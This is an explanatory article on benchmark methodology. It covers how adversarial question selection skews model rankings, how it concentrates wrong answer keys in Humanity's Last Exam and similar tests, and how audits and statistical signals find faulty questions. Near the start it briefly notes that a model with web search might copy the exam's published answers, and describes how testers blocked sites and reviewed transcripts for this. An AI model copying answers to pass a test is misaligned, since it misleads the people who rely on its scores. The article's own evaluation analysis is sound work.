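A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists two results for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 7.9 points higher when it could search the web and run code. This is the clearest measure of how much tools help. If they helped Claude Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, it would score about 66% without them, but this is a rough guess because a stronger model might gain more or less.

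A model with web search might also find the exam's published answers. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It then had Claude Opus 4.6 review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong where copying was confirmed. A tester who took fewer precautions could report a higher score for the same model.

Refusals can lower a score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, it was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted.

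The most consistent comparison uses scores that the exam's makers produced with the same prompt and judge. The best of these scores rose from 8.0% for o1 in early 2025 to 54.8% on the leaderboard in November 2026. The exam still clearly separated the top model from the second, with a gap of 8.3 points and confidence intervals that did not overlap. The models in second to sixth place were within 2.2 points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably.

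Some of the exam's official answers are wrong, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. To prepare for models approaching that limit, the makers maintain an updated version called HLE-Rolling. In September 2026, they corrected it using outside feedback and replaced some of the easy questions with harder ones from their private set. A model will probably score lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced, so scores on HLE-Rolling should be tracked separately from scores on the original exam.

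## How adversarial selection changes model rankings

Adversarial selection can change the ranking if it lowers the scores of the models used to screen the questions, and of related models, more than the scores of other models. It can also change the ranking if the remaining questions are so hard that chance determines much of the order. If it lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

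### Eighteen models as screeners and test-takers

In 2021, Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 language models whose scores on MNLI ranged from 60% to 91%. MNLI, like SNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They also used Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

The researchers trained each of the 18 models briefly on a small part of a dataset, and AFLite then used the model's internal representations to remove easy questions from the test set. This produced 18 filtered test sets per dataset, and a separately trained copy of each model answered the questions in all of them. Every dataset therefore had one ranking before filtering and 18 after it. The researchers repeated the training and filtering with different random seeds and averaged the results.

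Stronger screeners generally left questions that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% (chance is 33%) after the strongest screener, a version of DeBERTa, had filtered it. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance, perhaps because those tests were harder to begin with and AFLite's simple classifiers could find fewer easy questions to remove.

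The ranking of the models depended on which model screened the questions. Strong screeners badly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. A model usually fell several places when tested on questions it had screened itself. No model rose, and the only exceptions to the drop were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

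Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two benchmarks that people had written against a live model. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the 18 models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the screening model, scored markedly below chance. AdversarialQA, the reading test from *Beat the AI*, was harder for all models when its writers had faced a stronger screening model, and it seemed to lower the screening models' scores slightly more than the others'. This evidence is thin, because only two of the 18 models had screened questions for either benchmark.

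### Bias against the screener, or noise

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, because the result depends on which screener the benchmark's maker chose. Or the filter may leave many questions on which every model is close to guessing, so that luck has more influence on the rankings.

The second effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a test set shrinks from 10,000 questions to 2,000 and a model's score falls from 88% to 40%. The standard error of that score would rise from 0.3 points to 1.1. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average, and with a standard error of 1.1 points many of them would swap places by chance.

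Noise should move mid-ranked models up about as often as down, but self-screening moved almost all of them down. So the bias against the screener is probably real, though noise may explain much of the other changes in rank.

An experiment could separate noise from bias by splitting each filtered set into random halves and ranking the models on each half. If noise is the cause, the rankings from two halves of the same set will differ about as much as rankings from sets filtered by different screeners. If bias is the cause, both halves will produce the same ranking, and the order will change only with the screener. To measure the penalty for screening, the experimenter could replace one screener with an outside model of similar strength and see how much the replaced model's score improves.

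### What a model's own vote costs it

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied benchmarks screened by a panel of models, which drop a question when at least a set number of panel members answer it correctly. Li proved that a panel member never scores higher on the questions kept when it votes than on those kept when an outside model replaces it, provided that the answers used for voting are also the ones scored.

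Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two models on a panel of four pass it. The three models other than model K all fail 200 questions, so these stay in the benchmark whether or not K passes them, and K passes 60. On another 100 questions, exactly one of the other three models passes, so the benchmark keeps only the 50 that K fails. K therefore scores 60 out of 250, or 24%.

Now suppose an outside model replaces K in selecting the questions and also passes 50 of the 100 deciding questions. The benchmark again keeps 50, but K answers some of these correctly, say 20. K's score becomes 80 out of 250, or 32%. Using K to select questions therefore lowered its score by eight percentage points.

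On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty for screening models remained when they answered in a different prompt format, so it reflects these models' lasting weaknesses as well as bad luck on one attempt. When half of a screening panel came from one model family, other models from that family also did slightly worse than they would have with a more varied panel.

MMLU-Pro used a panel of this kind, and half of the votes came from the Llama 2 line. Li compared the original MMLU questions that survived MMLU-Pro's filter and review with random and equally difficult sets. Model rankings changed more on the surviving questions, mainly among models scoring near chance and models derived from Llama 2. This gives some support to both of Phang and colleagues' interpretations. Li found no clear rank reversals among the filtering models and the systems not derived from them.

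A milder filter can leave the ranking almost unchanged. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed only the questions that all seven panel members answered correctly, which left 1,696 of 2,665. They then repeated the selection with six members and tested the seventh on the remaining questions. The last column below is calculated from their figures, since the seven-member filter removes the same 969 correct answers from each member's total.

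| Model | All questions | Selected without its vote | Selected with its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (not on the panel) | 72.0% | 59.0% | – |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

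Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection preserves the ranking, and it nearly does. When each model's own vote was excluded, only Nemotron and Gemma-3 swapped places, and they had been less than a point apart. When all seven votes are counted, the panel members' order cannot change, because each loses the same number of correct answers.

In the comparison with an outsider, Qwen trailed gemma-4 by 1.9 points on all the questions but tied with it on the selected ones, and its lead over Nemotron grew from 1.1 points to 4.7. Adding a member's own vote lowered that member's score by 0.8 to 6.0 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most because it failed many questions that the other six passed.

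Difficulty alone does not necessarily make a ranking less accurate. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports that difficult texts found by an automated search separated models better than randomly chosen texts and produced a ranking closer to the one from the full collection.

### The two parts of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) makes it possible to estimate how far a model's score falls when that same model is used to screen the questions. The benchmark has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

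The paper gives average truth scores for the whole benchmark and for the unfiltered part, from which the filtered scores below follow.

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (screening model) | 28.4% | 14.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 25.8% | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.6% | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.8% | 28.8% | 33.0% |
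| GPT-J 6B | 28.7% | 23.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.8% | 28.9% | 29.3% |

The screening model scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, the largest drop of any model in the table. It was the least truthful GPT-3 model on the full benchmark, but it beat the 6.7B version by 2.6 points on the unfiltered questions. That lead is small for 380 questions, so the two models may be equally truthful.

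The paper's best-known finding is that larger models were generally less truthful. Selection exaggerated this result for the largest GPT-3 model, but it doesn't explain the whole trend. The GPT-Neo/J family wasn't used in the screening, and its score on unfiltered questions also fell with size, from 38.4% for the smallest model to 28.7% for GPT-J. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the wording alone can't have caused most of the failures.

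The writers had already learned what fooled GPT-3 when they wrote the unfiltered questions, so those questions are not a neutral sample either. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered questions therefore probably understates the effect of writing and selecting questions against GPT-3.

*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) found that two later GPT-3 models also did significantly better on the unfiltered part. They had to leave the filtered part out of their matching set of new questions because the original screening model was no longer available. A benchmark that depends on one commercial model's failures may become impossible to reproduce.

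### A filter that could favour the screeners

Selection can also favor the models used for screening. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful medical requests in Japanese. One model from each of five families responded to 3,350 candidate requests, and the benchmark kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Because the benchmark kept requests that some of these models had handled correctly, any selection bias should raise their families' scores.

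To check whether adversarial selection had affected the rankings, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five screening families with three models from outside them, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. The three outside models averaged 6.17 on a ten-point safety scale. Among the screening families, Claude (8.81) and GPT (8.75) scored far higher, Qwen (6.27) scored slightly higher, and Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) scored lower. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

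The researchers attribute the high scores to the Claude and GPT models' strong safety training, and point out that a general bias should have lifted all five families. That is plausible, but three outside models are too few to settle the question. The 15 models scored about 1.1 points higher on average than those three, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points. The true advantage could therefore be almost zero or large, and the data can't separate the effect of screening from real differences in safety.

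Another of their checks is only weak evidence that screening requests did not raise a model's own score. Claude Sonnet 4, which screened requests and also took the test, scored lower (9.06) than Claude Opus 4.1 (9.36), which took the test but did not screen. But Opus may be the safer model, in which case Sonnet could have benefited from the screening and still scored lower.

The makers could run a more direct test by ignoring one family's refusals, keeping only the requests that at least two of the other four screeners refused, and checking whether that family's position falls. All of these requests are already in the benchmark, so the makers would only need to rescore existing results.

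### What selection leaves out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial selection even when the screening model is not among the models ranked. Selection can leave a benchmark with no test of some skills that the task requires, because the screening model has already mastered them. A new model that lacks one of those skills would lose no points for it.

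Adversarial selection can also reward a model for being different rather than better. Suppose a benchmark keeps only the 200 of 1,000 questions that screening model G fails. Model H passes every question G passes, plus 50 of those 200. Model J makes quite different mistakes from G, so it could outscore H on the benchmark even if it passes fewer of the original 1,000 questions.

| Model | Questions G passes (800) | Questions G fails (200) | All 1,000 | Score on the filtered benchmark |
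|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 800 | 50 | 85% | 25% |
| J | 680 | 120 | 80% | 60% |

H is better overall, but J leads by 35 points on the filtered benchmark because its 120 new mistakes are on questions that the filter removed. Bowman and Dahl warn that a developer could exploit this by training a model on data chosen to make its errors differ from the screener's.

Model J's 35-point lead applies to only 20% of the pool, and Model H leads by 15 points on the other 80%. Readers who see only the filtered scores can't know this.

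Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, address several related objections. To keep testing earlier skills, they suggest scoring models on every past round of questions as well as on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compare this to software testing, where discarding old tests after writing new ones would be foolish. They also used two models with different architectures in the fourth round of Adversarial NLI.

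This addresses the loss of coverage well, provided the fixed test sets still include the skills the filter removes. Old adversarial rounds alone would not be enough, because they also leave out what earlier screening models could do. Kiela and colleagues admit that nobody can account for future models, and they assume that a varied group of strong models is a reasonable substitute. Such a group would make it harder for a model to gain points just because its failures differ from those of one screener, but it would not remove that advantage entirely.

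### Remedies

Li's results suggest that using several screeners from different model families reduces the harm to any one family. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining screeners, or weighting questions by how each screener rates them, although this takes more compute. The screeners can still lose ground to models outside the panel, and the rule for filtering questions matters as much as the choice of screeners. Dropping only the questions that every screener passes, as Huang and colleagues did, is much gentler than keeping only those that every screener fails.

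Leaving the screeners out of the ranking removes the most obvious unfairness, and Phang and colleagues advise against using the screening models to measure how hard a filtered benchmark is. But the screeners are often the leading models that readers most want to compare, and closely related models may still be at a disadvantage. Benchmark makers could instead publish each screener's score on questions selected using only the other screeners' answers. They can calculate this from stored answers if they also keep the questions that the panel rejected. Each screener would then have a slightly different test, so close results would need caution.

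**Including an unfiltered sample alongside the filtered questions** is the most useful remedy because it measures what the filter removed. The sample must be a random draw from the original pool, unlike TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions. If J passes all 50 of the extra questions that H passes, about 590 random questions would be enough to detect H's true five-point lead four times out of five. The sample would help much less in ranking models that are all close to perfect. Bowman and Dahl note that telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as telling 80% from 81%. A benchmark maker can therefore use the filtered part to separate the strongest models and the random sample to check whether their order also holds on ordinary questions.

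**Human baselines.** If people fail the selected questions as often as models do, the questions may be obscure or badly written instead of exposing a particular weakness in models. Sung and colleagues built this comparison into a measure called AdvScore, using item response theory to estimate the abilities of people and models on the same scale. For each question,

AdvScore = m / (1 + d) × (1 + k)

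Here m is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The value d is larger when human experts differ more in their estimated chance of success, which may be a sign of ambiguity. The bonus k = 1 − exp(−a) rises from 0 towards 1 as the question's discrimination a increases. If skilled people have an 80% chance and skilled models a 60% chance, with d = 0.1 and a = 1.5, then k is 0.78 and the score is 0.32. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

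A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions. Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models released between 2020 and 2024.

| Dataset | Type of question | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Questions that people wrote to fool models | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Questions that people wrote to fool models | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to check against facts | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions with two steps | −0.21 |

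TrickMe had the highest AdvScore in 2020, but its score dropped sharply over the next four years, and the scores of FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. Recalculating AdvScore with new models can therefore show when a dataset no longer exposes a weakness that models have and people don't. AdvQA ranks first partly because its makers used AdvScore to reward the question writers.

AdvScore compares people's performance with that of skilled models as a group. For Humanity's Last Exam, that comparison would need specialists in each field. Because AdvScore groups the models together, it doesn't check whether a dataset is fair to each of them. Questions aimed at one model family's weaknesses could have a high AdvScore and still rank that family too low.

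## Finding the wrong answer keys that selection concentrates

A model can also fail a question because the answer key is wrong. Adversarial selection keeps these questions along with the hard ones, so a few wrong keys in a large pool can make up a large part of the finished benchmark.

### How a 5% error rate can become 34%

Suppose that a share e of the questions in a pool have wrong keys, and that the screening model solves a share s of the sound questions. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, it fails all the faulty questions and a share 1 − s of the sound ones. Among the questions it fails, the faulty share is therefore

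faulty share = e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

The table applies this to a pool of 10,000 questions, 500 of which (5%) have wrong keys.

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions it fails | Faulty questions it fails | Faulty share of the questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
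| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

A better screening model removes more of the sound questions, so faulty ones make up a larger share of the benchmark. If it solves 90% of the sound questions, about 34% of the remaining questions are faulty, and even a perfect model could score only about 66%. The screening model might also sometimes match a wrong key, for example on a multiple-choice question, which would remove some faulty questions. If it did so 20% of the time, the faulty share would be 30% instead of 34%.

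Requiring repeated failures removes questions that a model failed by bad luck, but it also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 sound questions, requiring one failure left 260 questions and requiring three left 147. If the pool also contained 50 questions with wrong keys, they would make up 16% of the benchmark after one required failure and 25% after three.

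Real data show a similar pattern. In an experiment with 18 models, Phang and colleagues found that stronger screeners kept questions on which human annotators agreed less often. Low agreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since a sentence may have two defensible readings, but in either case a model can lose points for a reasonable answer.

The same risk arises when a tester removes easy questions to keep a benchmark difficult. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Models would almost never match a wrong key that consistently, so any questions with wrong keys are probably still among the 40. If there were two, their share would rise from 2.9% of the full set to 5% of the reduced set.

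Selection makes wrong keys easier to find. In the full pool of 10,000 questions, a checker would find one faulty question in every 20. After screening by a model that solves 90% of the sound questions, the checker would find about one in every three, and would need to check only 1,450 questions to find all 500. Benchmark makers should therefore save their most careful checking for the questions that survive screening.

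### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

If 5% of the 70,000 attempts to stump the models for Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answer keys, and all of those had stumped the models, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to expert review. The reviewers would have had to catch most of them. But reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

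In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed research, though an answer can conflict with such evidence without being proven false.

One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, predictions suggest it would be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the key is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. FutureHouse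 blamed these errors on the incentive to write questions that models fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that also confused the writers and reviewers.

The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. A revised version of their paper reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and that the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

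The makers also argued that this level of disagreement is normal for difficult expert-written benchmarks, since physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This reasonably explains why such questions are hard to write, but it doesn't make the scores easier to interpret. If the disputed keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 82% on those subjects. That figure can't be applied to the whole exam because much of it is mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether an answer is right.

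*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that required multi-step reasoning and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. That is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23% because the sample is small. The paper also dropped some questions because the problem itself was inconsistent or too vague, including three about imaginary universes whose rules did not determine a single answer.

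### HLE-Verified

The largest audit covers all 2,500 public questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, divided them into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer key and its explanation. Several models also made eight attempts at each question. Internal experts weighed this evidence before accepting a question as sound. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the questions they considered fixable, models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose the final version. The uncertain group contains questions the experts could not settle, for instance because they disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

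Some of the errors were clear. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because hardware rounding can produce small differences between them, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A medical question attributed a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye to damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

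The repaired group in the table includes questions where only the explanation was faulty, which has no effect on scores, so the table does not show that 73% of the exam's keys are wrong. Zhai and colleagues retested models on the text-only questions, and separately on those where they had changed the question or the key.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
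|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues' summary gives gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions, although their table shows an overall gain of 11.5 points for DeepSeek. For five of the seven models, the overall gain is 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a fault that could affect the score. This share is close to FutureHouse's estimate for chemistry and biology.

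The errors lowered every model's score but hardly affected the ranking. The only change in the ranking was that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had tied, ended up 0.6 points apart. The original exam therefore ranked the models more reliably than it measured how much they knew.

After the repairs, some models did much better on the repaired questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the others. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 52% and about 40%. Selection could explain this, because the screening models would have filtered out easy questions with correct keys but not those with wrong keys. Models would find those questions easy to get right once someone corrected the keys.

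But the repairs could also have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. Models helped to find the faults and propose the corrections, and one repair model was instructed to review earlier models' answers. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions, but an expert who has seen several models confidently give the same answer may find it persuasive. Outside experts could test how much this matters by solving a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key or any model's answer.

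Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops one of the models in the table, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That model gained 8.2 points, within the range of the other models' gains, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it. This comparison would not show a bias towards current models in general.

A tester who dropped the uncertain questions and used only the 1,811 sound and repaired ones would have a more reliable exam, but probably one with an even larger share of mathematics. The second stage repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because experts can check answers more objectively in those fields. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering, the humanities and social science remained uncertain.

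### HLE-Diamond

The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October 2026 and describes it as evenly split between reasoning and knowledge. The announcement gives no rule for choosing the questions or checking their answer keys, so users can't tell how much the refinement removed errors and how much it changed the difficulty.

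The even split between reasoning and knowledge questions affects the overall scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, or 68% overall. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning but only 50% on knowledge, or 64% overall. If reasoning made up 80% of the questions, the gap between them would shrink from 4 points to 1.6. Disputed answer keys could explain some of the lower knowledge scores, since obscure facts like those in FutureHouse's examples are hard to verify, but the models could equally be worse at recalling facts than at reasoning.

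According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once and another model marks the answers. Scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with scores on the original exam, because a model could score higher just because the questions changed.

### Checking the keys

The most dependable check is for an expert to solve the question before seeing the key. An expert who sees the key and a plausible explanation first may accept both too easily. If two experts independently reach the same answer and the key differs, the key is probably wrong. If the experts disagree with each other and with the key, the question may be ambiguous or too hard for them.

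At the pace of the experts who inspected FLAME's questions, having an expert check 2,500 questions once would take 1,000 hours and cost $50,000 at $50 an hour. Solving the hardest questions from scratch would take longer. A benchmark maker who can't afford to check every question can still check a random sample. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen questions are faulty, the error rate for the whole benchmark is about 10%, give or take four percentage points.

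Strong models can help find the questions that most need an expert's attention. The benchmark's maker gives each question to models from several developers and looks for cases where their answers match each other but not the key. When the answer is a specific number or name, models seldom reach the same wrong answer by chance, but they can repeat a misconception that was common in their training data.

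This method also misses errors that the models share with the key. FutureHouse traced the ampule answer to a possible source, a slide from a pharmacy board meeting that can easily give the impression of a one-hour limit. AI research tools often found the same slide and gave the same answer as the key, so checking only for disagreement between the models and the key would not have flagged the question.

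A model's stated confidence can also help identify flawed questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence on them rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, so low confidence may point to an unclear question. When the key is wrong, models can instead be confident in answers that don't match it. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

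### Statistical signs of a faulty question

Benchmark makers can also use existing results to look for faulty questions without reading them. A model's performance is commonly summarized as its average score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show that if this average contains all the information the benchmark provides about a model's ability, then every question must measure the same ability, and models that pass one question should be more likely to pass any other.

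The table gives an invented example with 80 models and two questions. The second question is sound in both rows.

| | Pass both | Pass only question 1 | Pass only question 2 | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 has the right key | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Question 1 has a wrong key | 5 | 15 | 35 | 25 |

The correlation is positive if "pass both" times "fail both" is larger than the product of the two middle columns. With the right key, the products are 900 and 100, so the correlation is positive. With the wrong key, they are 125 and 525, so it is negative. The stronger models now tend to fail question 1 because the wrong key marks their correct answers as wrong.

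Truong and colleagues use three signals based on this idea:

- **Tetrachoric correlation** treats each pass or fail as the result of a hidden continuous score crossing a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two questions are related. A question's signal is its average correlation with all the others.
- **Item scalability** adds up a question's covariances with all the other questions and compares the total with the variation expected by chance.
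- **Item-total correlation** measures whether models that pass the question also have higher total scores.

A negative or unusually low value suggests a fault in the question. Truong and colleagues used the first signal to flag 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks, and experts in the relevant subjects reviewed them. The method's precision was highest on one benchmark, where 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had a real fault, and lower on the other eight.

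The faults varied. In a Thai exam, software converting an image to text had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. In GSM8K, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Some medical questions referred to a photograph or chart that the benchmark did not include.

The method needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, and found that precision on GSM8K rose as they added models. Like the usual version of item response theory, the method also assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it may flag sound questions from the benchmark's smaller subjects. An expert should therefore review a flagged question before anyone removes it.

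These signals probably work worst on newly built adversarial benchmarks, where wrong keys are most concentrated. If every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. With only one or two passes, the correlation depends heavily on luck. When the leading models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, their results could have provided little information about most of its questions. The signals become more useful as stronger models appear, so benchmark makers should repeat the analysis after release.

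Truong and colleagues also tried using a model as a first reviewer. They gave OpenAI's o1 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and some sample answers, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid according to a human reviewer. This is limited evidence that o1 can find wrong keys, because only about one of the 100 questions had one. About 30 questions were invalid, but around 28 of those had marking problems like the "$7.00" example.

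### Platinum benchmarks

Wrong keys also distort scores on benchmarks whose questions weren't selected adversarially, once models answer nearly all the questions correctly. Suppose two models fail 1% and 3% of correctly keyed questions, and 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys. Their measured error rates are then about 6% and 8%, so the second model appears only a third worse than the first even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

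Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by revising well-known benchmarks into "platinum" versions. They looked for suspect questions where models' answers varied, and treated a question as invalid if it was ambiguous or had a wrong key. They labelled as invalid 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions that Truong and colleagues analysed. According to Truong and colleagues, the revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second among the models compared.

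Such a large change is possible because the best models' scores on GSM8K are so close that a few questions can determine their order. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the gaps in scores were larger, repairing about a quarter of the questions barely changed the models' order.

Truong and colleagues found the known faulty questions faster with their signals than with variation in the models' answers, and their expert identified 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the platinum revision had not flagged. The expert also counted marking problems, which Vendrow and colleagues did not, so some of the 16 may be invalid only under the broader definition.

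### When the corrected test agrees with the models

If models help decide which questions are faulty, the revised benchmark may simply match their answers more often. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong keys. On a different but overlapping set of 200 questions, the leading models all give the same answer, and it differs from the key. The models are right on 120 of these, but on the other 80 the key is right and the models share a mistake.

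| What the maker does with the 200 disputed questions | Questions left | Wrong keys left | Questions that still expose the shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 80 |
| Deletes them all | 800 | 80 (10%) | 0 |
| Adopts the models' answers as the new keys | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 0 |
| Has experts decide each one correctly | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 80 |

Both automatic methods reduce the number of wrong keys, but they also remove every question that could reveal the models' shared mistakes, and those may be the most useful questions in the set. Adopting the models' answers would also penalize future models for being right, since a new model that answered all 80 of those questions correctly would lose eight percentage points.

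Zhai and colleagues took some precautions against this. They did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right, and they sent questions that every model failed back to experts instead of deleting them automatically. They also argue that excluding a doubtful question is safer than including a faulty one, because excluding a valid question mainly reduces coverage without adding measurement error. That is true if the excluded questions are a random selection, but if models fail them more often than the rest, excluding them raises scores.

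Researchers sometimes have good reasons to remove questions that no model answers correctly. *FUSE* (2026) tests ways of choosing the best of 50 answers to a question, using 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It leaves out questions with no correct responses, because no method could choose a correct one. On the remaining questions, a randomly chosen response was correct 52.1% of the time. That figure would be a poor estimate of performance on the whole exam, because the rule removes the hardest valid questions along with many of the faulty ones.

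A benchmark maker can reduce the risk by having experts record their own answers before they see the models' answers. Experts should also check a random sample of the questions that nobody disputed, because the models and the key may share the same wrong answer. The maker can put questions that remain unsettled in a separate group, as in HLE-Verified, and publish scores with and without them. If a model's lead disappears when the unsettled questions are left out, readers know that the lead depends on keys that experts could not confirm.

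## Shortening a benchmark without losing its rankings or its breadth

Developers want to test every new version of a model, but even a benchmark with sound questions and correct answer keys may be too expensive to run that often. According to *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), running one model on HELM, a large collection of tests, took more than 4,000 GPU hours or cost more than $10,000 in API fees. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note in *EvalBuilder* (2026) that a single run on long research or engineering tasks can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

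Benchmark makers therefore look for a small subset of prompts that gives nearly the same results as the full set. This could mean keeping the same model ranking, scores or range of content, and a subset can keep one of these while losing another.

Some methods pick questions using earlier models' answers. Others pick dissimilar questions using only their text, so they also work on a new benchmark with no model results. Both are usually compared with a random subset of the same size, which takes no effort to choose and is surprisingly hard to outperform.

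### Selecting from past results

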